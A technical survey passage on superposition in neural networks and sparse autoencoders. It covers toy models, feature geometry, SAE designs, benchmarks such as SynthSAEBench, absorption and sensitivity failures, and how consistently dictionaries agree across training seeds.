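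Most of this work descends from a toy model that Elhage and colleagues built in 2022 to find out whether training would produce superposition at all. Each input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then rebuild it:

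$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction that the network gives to feature $i$. The same direction serves for writing the feature and for reading it back, and $b$ is a list of learned offsets, or biases. Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance $I_i$ that the researcher chooses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

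Without the ReLU, the network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. If the features are active most of the time, a network with five features and two dimensions represents only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. If all five are equally important and each is active on only 5% of inputs, the network represents them all, and their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

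The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees, so with directions of length one the overlaps are 0.309 and −0.809. Suppose that only feature 1 is active, at strength 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, the five readings are

$$(1,\; 0.309,\; -0.809,\; -0.809,\; 0.309).$$

The ReLU turns the two negative readings into zeros, which is correct, so negative interference causes no error here. The two neighbours still read 0.309. A bias of −0.309 would bring them to zero, but it would also lower the correct reading to 0.691. The network can compensate by lengthening its directions. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, the readings are exactly $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. However, faint features are lost, since a feature with strength 0.3 now reads zero. As a compromise, trained networks use a slightly negative bias, which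 leaves some noise.

The errors are larger when two features are active. If features 1 and 3 are both fully active, the same settings give readings of zero for both and 0.447 for feature 2, which is absent. This arrangement works only because such inputs are rare. When each feature is active 5% of the time, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature and only 2.3% have two or more.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out the trade-off for an even smaller case, with two on-or-off features stored in one dimension as +1 and −1. If each is on with probability $p$, independently of the other, a ReLU readout fails only when both are on and cancel out, which gives an expected squared error of $2p^2$. Keeping one feature and always reporting the other as absent gives an expected error of $p$, so sharing the dimension is better whenever $p$ is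 below one half. The example also shows that a poor linear fit is weak evidence that a feature is missing. The best linear estimate of either feature explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are, while the ReLU readout explains about 95% at $p = 0.05$.

In the trained toy models, a feature's fate changes abruptly as its sparsity or importance changes. It may be absent, share space or have a dimension to itself. If one corner of the pentagon becomes rare enough, the figure snaps into two pairs of opposite directions and the network drops the rare feature. Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

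$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length one. In the pentagon this is $1/(1 + 2\times 0.309^2 + 2\times 0.809^2) = 2/5$. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values bunch at fractions such as 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which correspond to opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra.

Elhage and colleagues describe some of this geometry as "too elegant to be true" and suspect that it is partly specific to the toy model. They expect superposition, and the mix of single-feature and polysemantic neurons, to occur in real networks too. The experiment showed that ordinary training can produce superposition without anyone designing it in. But the researchers put the sparse features in by hand, so the result can't show that language models have such features.

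### Storing features and computing with them

The network above only has to reproduce its input. Layers in a real model compute new values, which is harder to do with shared neurons than storing features is. Elhage and colleagues tested this kind of computation by training networks to output the absolute values of inputs between −1 and 1. Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, a network without sharing needs two hidden neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. Each neuron handled one feature when the features were dense, but when they were sparse enough, networks with 40 neurons and 100 features shared neurons and handled more than 40 features.

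Many of the shared neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several minor ones with small weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from the main feature, while its weaker activations come from a mixture of features. Researchers have found the same pattern in language models, where a neuron can seem to respond to a single feature if someone checks only its top examples.

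In one of the networks, two features, A and B, share a neuron. The neuron reads positive values of A with weight 2 and negative values of B with weight ½, and writes to output A with weight ½ and to output B with weight 2. When B is −1, the neuron adds the correct 1 to output B and only 0.25 to output A. When A is 1, it adds the correct 1 to output A but also a spurious 4 to output B. A second neuron pushes output B well below zero whenever A is active, and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero.

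Shi and colleagues report a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit on how many on-or-off features a layer can store and compute with when only a few are active at once. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width $m$. But a network design with fixed depth and numerical precision can handle any requested list of "A and B" combinations only if the list has at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ entries. This limit applies to a general design, so a network built for one particular list may need less width.

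Hänni and others designed a network that computes every such pair. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires only when at least two of its inputs are on. One can read off "A and B" by averaging the neurons connected to both. The construction shows that computing in superposition is possible, but the width at which it is guaranteed to work grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features, a factor that alone is about 25 billion for a million features. Hänni and others also showed that suitable random layers make all the pairs readable, with an error that shrinks as the layer widens. A probe that finds "A and B" in a layer may therefore have found something that no later layer uses.

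### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

None of these constructions shows that training would produce them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* described a trained network that seemed to have learned one, which was built as a test case for decomposing weights. It had 50 neurons and had to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 sparse inputs. The obvious solution gives one neuron each to 50 of the inputs and ignores the rest, for an average loss of 0.0833 per feature. The trained network had a lower loss. Its makers already suspected that this "compressed computation" might differ from computation in superposition, because the solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than it should.

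Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The inputs did not reach the neurons directly. A fixed random matrix $W_E$ first placed each one along its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and the transpose of that matrix read the results out again. Random directions are not quite perpendicular, so every input leaked a little into the other outputs, and the network could lower its loss by cancelling leaks. In algebraic terms, the neurons' real target was

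$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E W_E^{\top}.$$

When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs vanished. When a network trained with leaks was then trained without them, its loss immediately rose to that of the obvious solution. Making $M$ larger increased the advantage, up to a point. Weights they derived from $M$ alone reproduced the pattern of losses, but the losses were higher than the trained network's, so they could not fully reconstruct what the network was doing. The "probably" in their title seems fair, though the experiment with $M = 0$ is strong evidence against the original interpretation.

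In the follow-up paper *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) got a similar network to share its neurons by changing the loss. (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) They removed the residual connection, which also removed the leaks. The network still learned only half of the 100 features under squared error, but it learned all of them about equally well when the loss used the fourth power of the error. One error of 1 and four errors of 0.5 have the same total squared error, but under the fourth power the four smaller errors add up to only a quarter as much, so the loss is lower when the error is spread out. Every exponent they tried above 2, starting with 2.5, had the same effect.

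Shi and colleagues also worked out most of the mechanism. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of ten to twelve features. The output weights roughly invert the input weights. When they moved the activation values produced by one feature onto another feature's neurons, the second feature had the largest output in every pair they tried, so the set of active neurons identifies the feature. A simplified copy, with the same sets of neurons but only three adjustable numbers, had 1.13 times the trained network's loss. Ignoring half the features gave 28 times that loss. The computation is still approximate, with a reported average output slope of about 0.81 where it should be 1.

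Training can produce computation in superposition, but whether it does depends on seemingly minor details. In the absolute-value networks, features shared neurons under ordinary squared error, possibly because these networks had biases and a final ReLU to clip off interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network had neither. Language models train on a third kind of loss, based on the probability they assign to the next token, and we can't tell from these experiments which toy case that most resembles.

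### When interference helps

The features in these toy models mostly occur independently of one another, but real features don't. For example, a text that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December. When Elhage and colleagues linked features in small groups, their networks made features that occur together perpendicular where there was room and put them side by side where there wasn't. Features that never occur together tended to get opposite directions.

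Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, took their correlations from real text. Each feature is one of 10,000 common words, and each input records which of those words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. They trained the 2022 network on 1.6 million of these inputs. Its reading of word $i$ is

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big),$$

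where $f_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is that word's direction. The sum is the interference. In the pentagon it was noise to get rid of, but with correlated words it can be part of the signal.

Suppose, for example, that two words nearly always occur together, and that their directions are 60 degrees apart, each with a squared length of 2/3. When both words are present, the readout for each is 2/3 from its own direction plus 1/3 from the other's, which adds up to 1. Perpendicular directions would each need a squared length of 1 to give the same total. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the overlapping arrangement. When only one word occurs, the readout for the absent word is 1/3 instead of 0, and a negative bias can remove some or all of that error.

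The trained networks used both mechanisms. The word "Beatles" is too rare to get a dimension nearly to itself. The network hardly recovers the word when it is presented alone, but explains more than half of its variance in real passages, because the band members' surnames and other related words add to the reading for "Beatles". Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing the word. When similar words occur without "Beatles", the bias and the ReLU reduce the false reading.

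This arrangement puts related words near each other. With 200 dimensions, the directions formed clear clusters, such as sports, verbs and personal names. The clusters faded with 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay. The months formed a circle in calendar order because January shares more passages with December and February than with August. The same circle is present in the raw word counts, without any network.

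That matters for interpreting the circles that Engels and colleagues found in language models. Correlations and a shortage of space are enough to produce a circle, so its shape alone doesn't show that a model calculates with it. Networks trained on clock-like arithmetic do calculate with circles, and these circles form even when the inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches the pattern of which features occur together. They did this in their toy models but leave it as an open problem for larger ones. Their results also raise a doubt about methods that favour nearly perpendicular directions, such as the modified SAE of Nelson and colleagues, because the overlap between directions in these toy models is useful to the network.

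### Sparse autoencoders with the wrong number of active latents

Researchers can use synthetic data to test the tools as well as the theory. Anyone who trains an SAE must choose, directly or through the sparsity penalty, how many latents are active on an average input, a number called L0. Researchers have mostly treated this choice as a matter of taste, since fewer active latents give a simpler description and more give a better reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested whether L0 has a correct value.

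The researchers started with a case that should be easy. Five features had perpendicular directions in 20 dimensions, so there was no superposition. On average two features were active, and the first tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. They then set a second SAE to the correct solution by hand and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature's direction. When the first feature instead tended to be absent in the presence of the others, this component was negative. They suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative Harry Potter component because the two topics rarely occur together.

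The limit on active latents causes this. When two features are active but only one latent can be active, a latent for the first feature alone recovers none of the second. A latent tilted towards the second recovers part of it, so tilting lowers the average error if the two features occur together often enough.

In a larger test, with 50 features and 11 active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 11 found every feature. With an L0 of 18, some latents were wrong, and with an L0 of 5, all of them were. Yet the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for an SAE with the true directions and the same L0. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity, and on such a plot the correct SAE would look worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local optimum, so better training would not help.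 Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 midway through training still led to the right features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many wrong ones.

The true features of a language model are unknown, so the researchers looked for a measure that could indicate the right L0 without them. In the toy data, the average overlap between latents' directions is lowest at the true L0. In SAEs they trained on two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the overlap climbed steeply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs were also best at detecting labelled properties of text at an L0 of around 200. The two measures agree well at low L0, which makes it plausible that the many publicly available SAEs with an L0 below 100 mix features. For Gemma, however, the overlap stays low over such a wide range of L0 that it can rule out bad values but not identify the best one.

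### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

To get closer to the scale of a language model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, went from five or fifty features to 16,384 in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. A few features are common and most are rare, as with words. About two thirds belong to trees in which a child feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings exclude one another, as "dog" and "bird" might under "animal". The features also have weak random correlations with one another. Every activation is still an exact sum of feature directions plus a constant, so the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction.

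They trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million of these activations, with 4,096 latents each and L0 between 15 and 45. To score an SAE, they paired each latent with the feature whose direction it matched best and checked whether the two were active on the same inputs. The score, called F1, is 1 if the latent is active on exactly the inputs where the feature is active. The best SAEs averaged about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect those features.

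The Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features best, although it rebuilt activations poorly. It requires the first few latents to rebuild the activation on their own, then a larger group, and so on up to the full set. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstructions but poor features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit rebuilt the activations even better while its features got worse, apparently because it exploited accidental overlaps between directions. This problem could be detected only because the true features were known. On a language model, the better reconstruction would have looked like an improvement.

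The comparison with probes is not quite even, because the probes had labels and the SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, which by itself encourages latents that mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are features, so a good method should still work. But the scoring favors the SAEs, because it averages over latents, and a feature that no latent matches doesn't lower the average. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) has since used *SynthSAEBench* to check other benchmarks. It adds SAEs with random or shuffled weights and a perfect SAE made from the true directions, which a sound benchmark should score far above the others.

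Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is SAEs and how people train them, not the linear representation hypothesis. The scores support the claim about SAEs, because a method that makes mistakes on data built to suit it will probably make them on a language model too, unless the synthetic data are harder in some way nobody has noticed. But the scores don't rule out a problem with the hypothesis, because data made entirely of straight directions can't show how much of a language model's activity takes some other form. SAEs trained on language models could easily suffer both from their own flaws and from activity that doesn't fit the hypothesis. A perfect score on the benchmark would make an SAE design worth trying on a language model, but for the same reason, its latents there would still need separate evidence.

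## Sparse dictionaries trained on language models

Researchers judge an SAE's latents in a real language model by the texts that activate them and by their effects on the model's output. The latents in the large dictionaries of 2023 and 2024 looked much better than neurons on both measures. Later work has focused on what the dictionaries leave out.

### Fitting and labelling

The basic procedure has changed little since 2023. Researchers run the model on a large body of text, record its activations at one layer, and train the SAE to reconstruct them. They then run more text through both networks and collect passages that activate each latent. A person or another language model reads the passages and writes a short label, such as "Arabic script".

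A label can be wrong because the latent fires on texts that don't fit it (poor *specificity*) or fails to fire on texts that do (poor *sensitivity*). Specificity is easier to check, because the passages that activate the latent have already been collected. Checking sensitivity requires finding or writing new texts that fit the label. In a common automated test, a language model receives only the label and predicts how strongly the latent will fire on new passages. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) warn that this kind of scoring can favour labels that are too broad. They cite a latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which a label covering every "stop" still scored well.

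Researchers can also change a latent while the model runs. If they set an Arabic latent to zero, the model should get worse at predicting Arabic text and little else.

### The one-layer study of 2023

Bricken and colleagues concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 latents, eight times the number of neurons in their one-layer model. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which one latent fired. That share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. Setting the latent to zero hurt the model's predictions of Arabic text. The neuron that tracked the latent most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone examining individual neurons would have missed it. But the latent did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic latent did.

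To judge more typical latents, one of the researchers rated 412 samples from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples included weak as well as strong activations, because many neurons seem interpretable only when they are strongly active. A rating above 8 meant roughly that the latent or neuron was quite interpretable. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, so the rater could not guess what a typical neuron represented.

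An automated test showed a smaller gap between latents and neurons. Using only a unit's label, Anthropic's model Claude tried to distinguish the tokens that the unit makes most likely from random tokens. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Millions of latents for Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model is much simpler than a commercial one, so it was unclear whether the method would scale. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Fewer than 300 latents fired per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

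Many latents were far more abstract than "Arabic script". One fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Another fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained no images.

Templeton and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about a thousand activations of each of four latents fit that latent's label. Strong activations nearly always fit, but weak ones fit less closely. The bridge latent, for example, fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers chose these four latents because they were easy to describe, but in a separate automated test, 100 random latents scored higher on average than 100 random neurons. Setting latents to artificially high values changed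 the model's output in ways that matched their labels. Templeton and colleagues largely left sensitivity, which was harder to measure, to future work.

Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. The model could list every London borough, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a latent. More common concepts were generally more likely to have their own latent, and frequency was the main factor. A concept's chance of having one passed 50% when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that ever fired. By that rule, a concept that turns up once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents. Information can be present without its own latent, since latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. Still, Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features with existing methods would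 take more computing power than training the model had.

### Repairs to the basic design

The original sparsity penalty distorts the latents' strengths. Suppose a latent has exactly the right direction, of length one, and the feature's true strength is $s$. For latent activation $f$, the loss is

$$(s-f)^2 + \lambda f,$$

which is smallest at $f = s - \lambda/2$. The SAE therefore underestimates the strength by $\lambda/2$ even when it has found the right feature, and a feature with strength below $\lambda/2$ disappears. This is called *shrinkage*.

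The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues enforces sparsity by allowing at most $k$ active latents per token, so it needs no sparsity penalty and researchers can set the number of active latents directly. At equal sparsity, it reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version, and the advantage grew with dictionary size.

Gao and colleagues also reduced the number of *dead latents*, which stop firing during training. In Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs, about 2%, 35% and 65% of latents were dead, so the largest had only about 12 million working latents. Gao and colleagues started each latent's encoder and decoder vectors in the same direction and trained the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. Only 7% of the 16 million latents in their SAE for GPT-4 were dead, whereas up to 90% died in tests without these measures.

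A fixed $k$ gives every token the same number of active latents, however much there is to represent. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch of tokens. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. An input $z_i$ above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below becomes zero. The penalty depends on how many latents are active, not how strongly they activate, which removes the cause of shrinkage. Google DeepMind used this design for Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. According to Shi and colleagues, training the collection took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3.

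All these versions are still trained to reconstruct activations, but activations can vary a lot along a direction without affecting what the model does. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 latents around a single high-variance direction. Beyond the first token, replacing the model's values along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained partly on the model's output used two latents around that direction.

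*Transcoders* have a different target. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output through a sparse set of latents, so it imitates the computation. This makes it easier to trace how one latent affects another in a later layer. If latent $j$ is active, the direct contribution of an earlier latent $i$ to its input is

$$f_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j),$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ its output direction and $e_j$ the input direction of latent $j$. Only $f_i$ depends on the text. Between two SAE latents, the same path would run through the MLP's nonlinear function, and its strength would change with every input.

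A cross-layer transcoder lets each latent contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones. In an 18-layer model, this raised the share of input-to-output influence that passed only through latents from 37% to 61%. The remaining 39% passed through error terms that nobody has interpreted. These analyses also hold the attention patterns fixed, so they can't explain why the model attended to one word over another. Transcoders matched or beat SAEs at reconstruction in tests on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, but Gemma Scope reported that they did worse. Unequal tuning is one possible reason for the difference.

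### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers can directly measure what an SAE misses by replacing the original activations with its reconstructions and letting the model continue. The model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, then rises. Replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss much more, and researchers often report *loss recovered*, the percentage of that larger rise that the reconstructions avoid. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary scored 79%, and one with 131,072 latents scored 94.5%. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2%.

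These percentages make the reconstructions look better than they are, because the baseline is a model whose residual stream has been set to zero, and almost any reconstruction does better than that. If a model's normal loss were 2 and zeros raised it to 12, a score of 98.2% would correspond to a loss of 2.18. Even small reductions in loss take large increases in training compute, so Gao and colleagues converted the rise in loss into compute. When they inserted their reconstructions at a single layer, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. That is a serious shortfall for anyone who hopes to explain all of a model's behaviour.

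The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct has structure, so it matters more than random noise would. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) subtracted reconstructions from the original activations of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tried to predict the remaining error. A linear function of the activation explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, averaged over coordinates. A second linear function explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Large and small SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

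The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, which fits the idea that it contains features the SAE has not learned. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when the number of active latents was held fixed. Both parts raised the model's loss in proportion to their size. New SAEs trained on the unpredictable part produced less interpretable latents than those trained on the predictable part, but their reconstructions were only slightly worse, with 59% of the variance unexplained compared with 54%.

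For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve as

$$\text{fraction of variance unexplained} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317},$$

where $m$ is the number of latents. This works out to about 31% at 16,384 latents and 22% at a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. The floor is an extrapolation, and a different kind of dictionary might not have it. Gao and colleagues also needed a constant of this kind to fit their results, and suggested that activations might contain something close to unstructured noise. Dense features are another candidate.

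### Splitting, absorption and missed texts

A larger dictionary often splits one broad latent into several narrow ones, which is called *feature splitting*. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Splitting needn't be a problem if the narrow latents have clear labels and someone can find them all, but it makes the number of latents a poor estimate of the number of features.

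Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent remains and seems to work. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines a Gemma Scope latent that fires on words beginning with S. It did not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word correctly. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction overlapped with that of a probe for "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the first latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it on this word strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe direction from the latent, ablating it had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the "short" latent was supplying the first-letter information in place of the general one.

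The original sparsity penalty is lower for this arrangement, just as it is for merged units. If the two features have perpendicular directions of length one and are both active at strength 1, the penalty is 2 with separate latents and about 1.41 with a single latent along their sum, for the same reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues tested an SAE on four synthetic features in 50 dimensions. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when one feature occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

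*HiPACE* (2026) derives a threshold for a related trade-off, in which one latent for a whole family replaces the latents for its members. Suppose $k$ members are active, each differs from the family direction by a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$, and every active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate latents cost $k\lambda$ and leave no error. A single family latent costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$. The two are equal at

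$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1},$$

and above that value the family latent is cheaper. *HiPACE* calls this absorption too, although here the specific latents disappear, whereas in the "short" example the general one developed a gap.

Absorption is one cause of poor sensitivity. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for poor sensitivity of any kind. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, asked the model to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. The test used no written label, so a bad label couldn't cause a low score. Of the latents they tested in a million-latent Gemma Scope SAE, 1,347 had high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth.

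The failures seem to be due mostly to the latents, not to poor imitations among the new passages. Human raters, who did not know where each passage came from, judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. The figure of about 6% for well-labelled latents with low sensitivity covers only the latents left after Tian and colleagues excluded rare ones and those that stopped firing when their passages were shortened. These exclusions removed 79% of latents in SAEs of this size. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got wider.

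Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce absorption. Their first latents must reconstruct the activation without the later ones, so a specialized later latent can't fill gaps left by a general early one. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes the usual absorption score as the share of a concept's cases that its main latent misses and others cover. If the "starts with S" latent misses three in ten words that start with S and other latents cover them, the score is 30%. On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka design cut the score for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05 at equal sparsity, while explaining only two percentage points less of the variance. But the test covers only first letters, and in models trained on board games, where researchers know many of the relevant properties, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other SAEs.

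Researchers are still looking for better designs. *Tree SAE* (2026) tries to learn the hierarchy among features explicitly. In *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*, the AI system Claude searched for improvements on the *SynthSAEBench* data. The author suspects that many of the high scores come from over-optimising for that one synthetic model, and plans to test next on synthetic data with different properties.

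### The latents that contribute most

Most quality scores weight all latents equally, although a few latents account for much of the activity. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 SAEs and ranked their latents by *dominance*, a latent's average share of the total activation. In the median SAE, which has thousands of latents, the ten that fired most often made up 7.8% of the activation on an input.

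Zhang and Wang also changed how labels were tested. A latent that fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles may never fire in a random sample of text, because both are rare. Predictions based on the label "Socrates" would then score perfectly, even though the label omits Los Angeles. They instead gave a language model the label and three passages on which the latent's activation was low, medium and high, and asked it to order the passages by activation. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. The model ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the others.

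This difference is small and appeared in only about 65% of the SAEs. It was not significant for JumpReLU SAEs or for Gated SAEs, another design that counters shrinkage. But it remained when comparing latents that fire about equally often, and a separate test on synthetic SAEs, with known concepts and no language model as judge, found a difference in the same direction. The case for hidden polysemanticity is therefore reasonable, but the typical dominant latent is only slightly worse than the rest.

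Redundancy was more pronounced. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times the average number of near-duplicates, meaning other latents whose output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with their own. Zhang and Wang describe one form of this, *feature sharding*, in which several latents write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "my" and "whose". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations where neither latent was active, both raised the score of the same target word by similar amounts, and their effects on the output were nearly parallel. Someone who labelled these latents only from the texts that activate them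 would take them for two unrelated features.

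## Whether dictionaries survive new seeds, new sizes and random controls

You can't tell from a single dictionary which latents reflect the model and which are accidents of the training run. If the latents are the model's own units, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them again, even with a different random seed or number of latents. An SAE with some of its parts fixed at random values should also do clearly worse than a fully trained one. Tests of both predictions have been less favourable to SAEs than the scores in the previous section.

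### Two runs on the same data

Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so latents in two SAEs can't be matched by position. Paulo and Belrose instead used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent exactly one partner and maximizes the total cosine similarity of the pairs. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

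Only 42% of the latents met this standard. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The agreement is far above chance, since the best match among 32,768 random directions in this space would have a similarity of only about 0.15. The similarities fell into two fairly distinct groups, close matches and poor ones, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact cutoff.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Latents that appeared in more runs had better labels on average, but some of the unmatched ones were easy to interpret. For example, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. The latent paired with it had a similarity of about 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

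Agreement rose with longer training. It fell when the SAE had more latents or more of them active at once, and it was lower for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs with the original sparsity penalty. These differences help explain why earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 reported agreement above 90%. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so similarities among them may partly reflect their shared starting point.

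SAEs also agree more when they are trained on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a close match in the reference rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million was already close to the reference in reconstruction and in how well single latents detected labelled concepts. In two of the paper's three example pairs of matched latents, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that both SAEs started from the same random weights. SAEs trained from different seeds would probably agree even less.

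### Making consistency a standard

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that researchers should measure agreement between runs routinely and try to increase it. Labelling a dictionary takes a lot of work, and the labels are of little use for the next SAE if its latents are different. They propose the average similarity of the matched directions as a measure. For two dictionaries of $m$ latents, with directions $a_i$ and $a'_j$, it is

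$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|a_i\cdot a'_{\pi(i)}|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a'_{\pi(i)}\rVert},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing the latents one to one. TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations reached 0.80, and higher scores went with more similar labels. Song and colleagues conclude that consistency is achievable with the right design.

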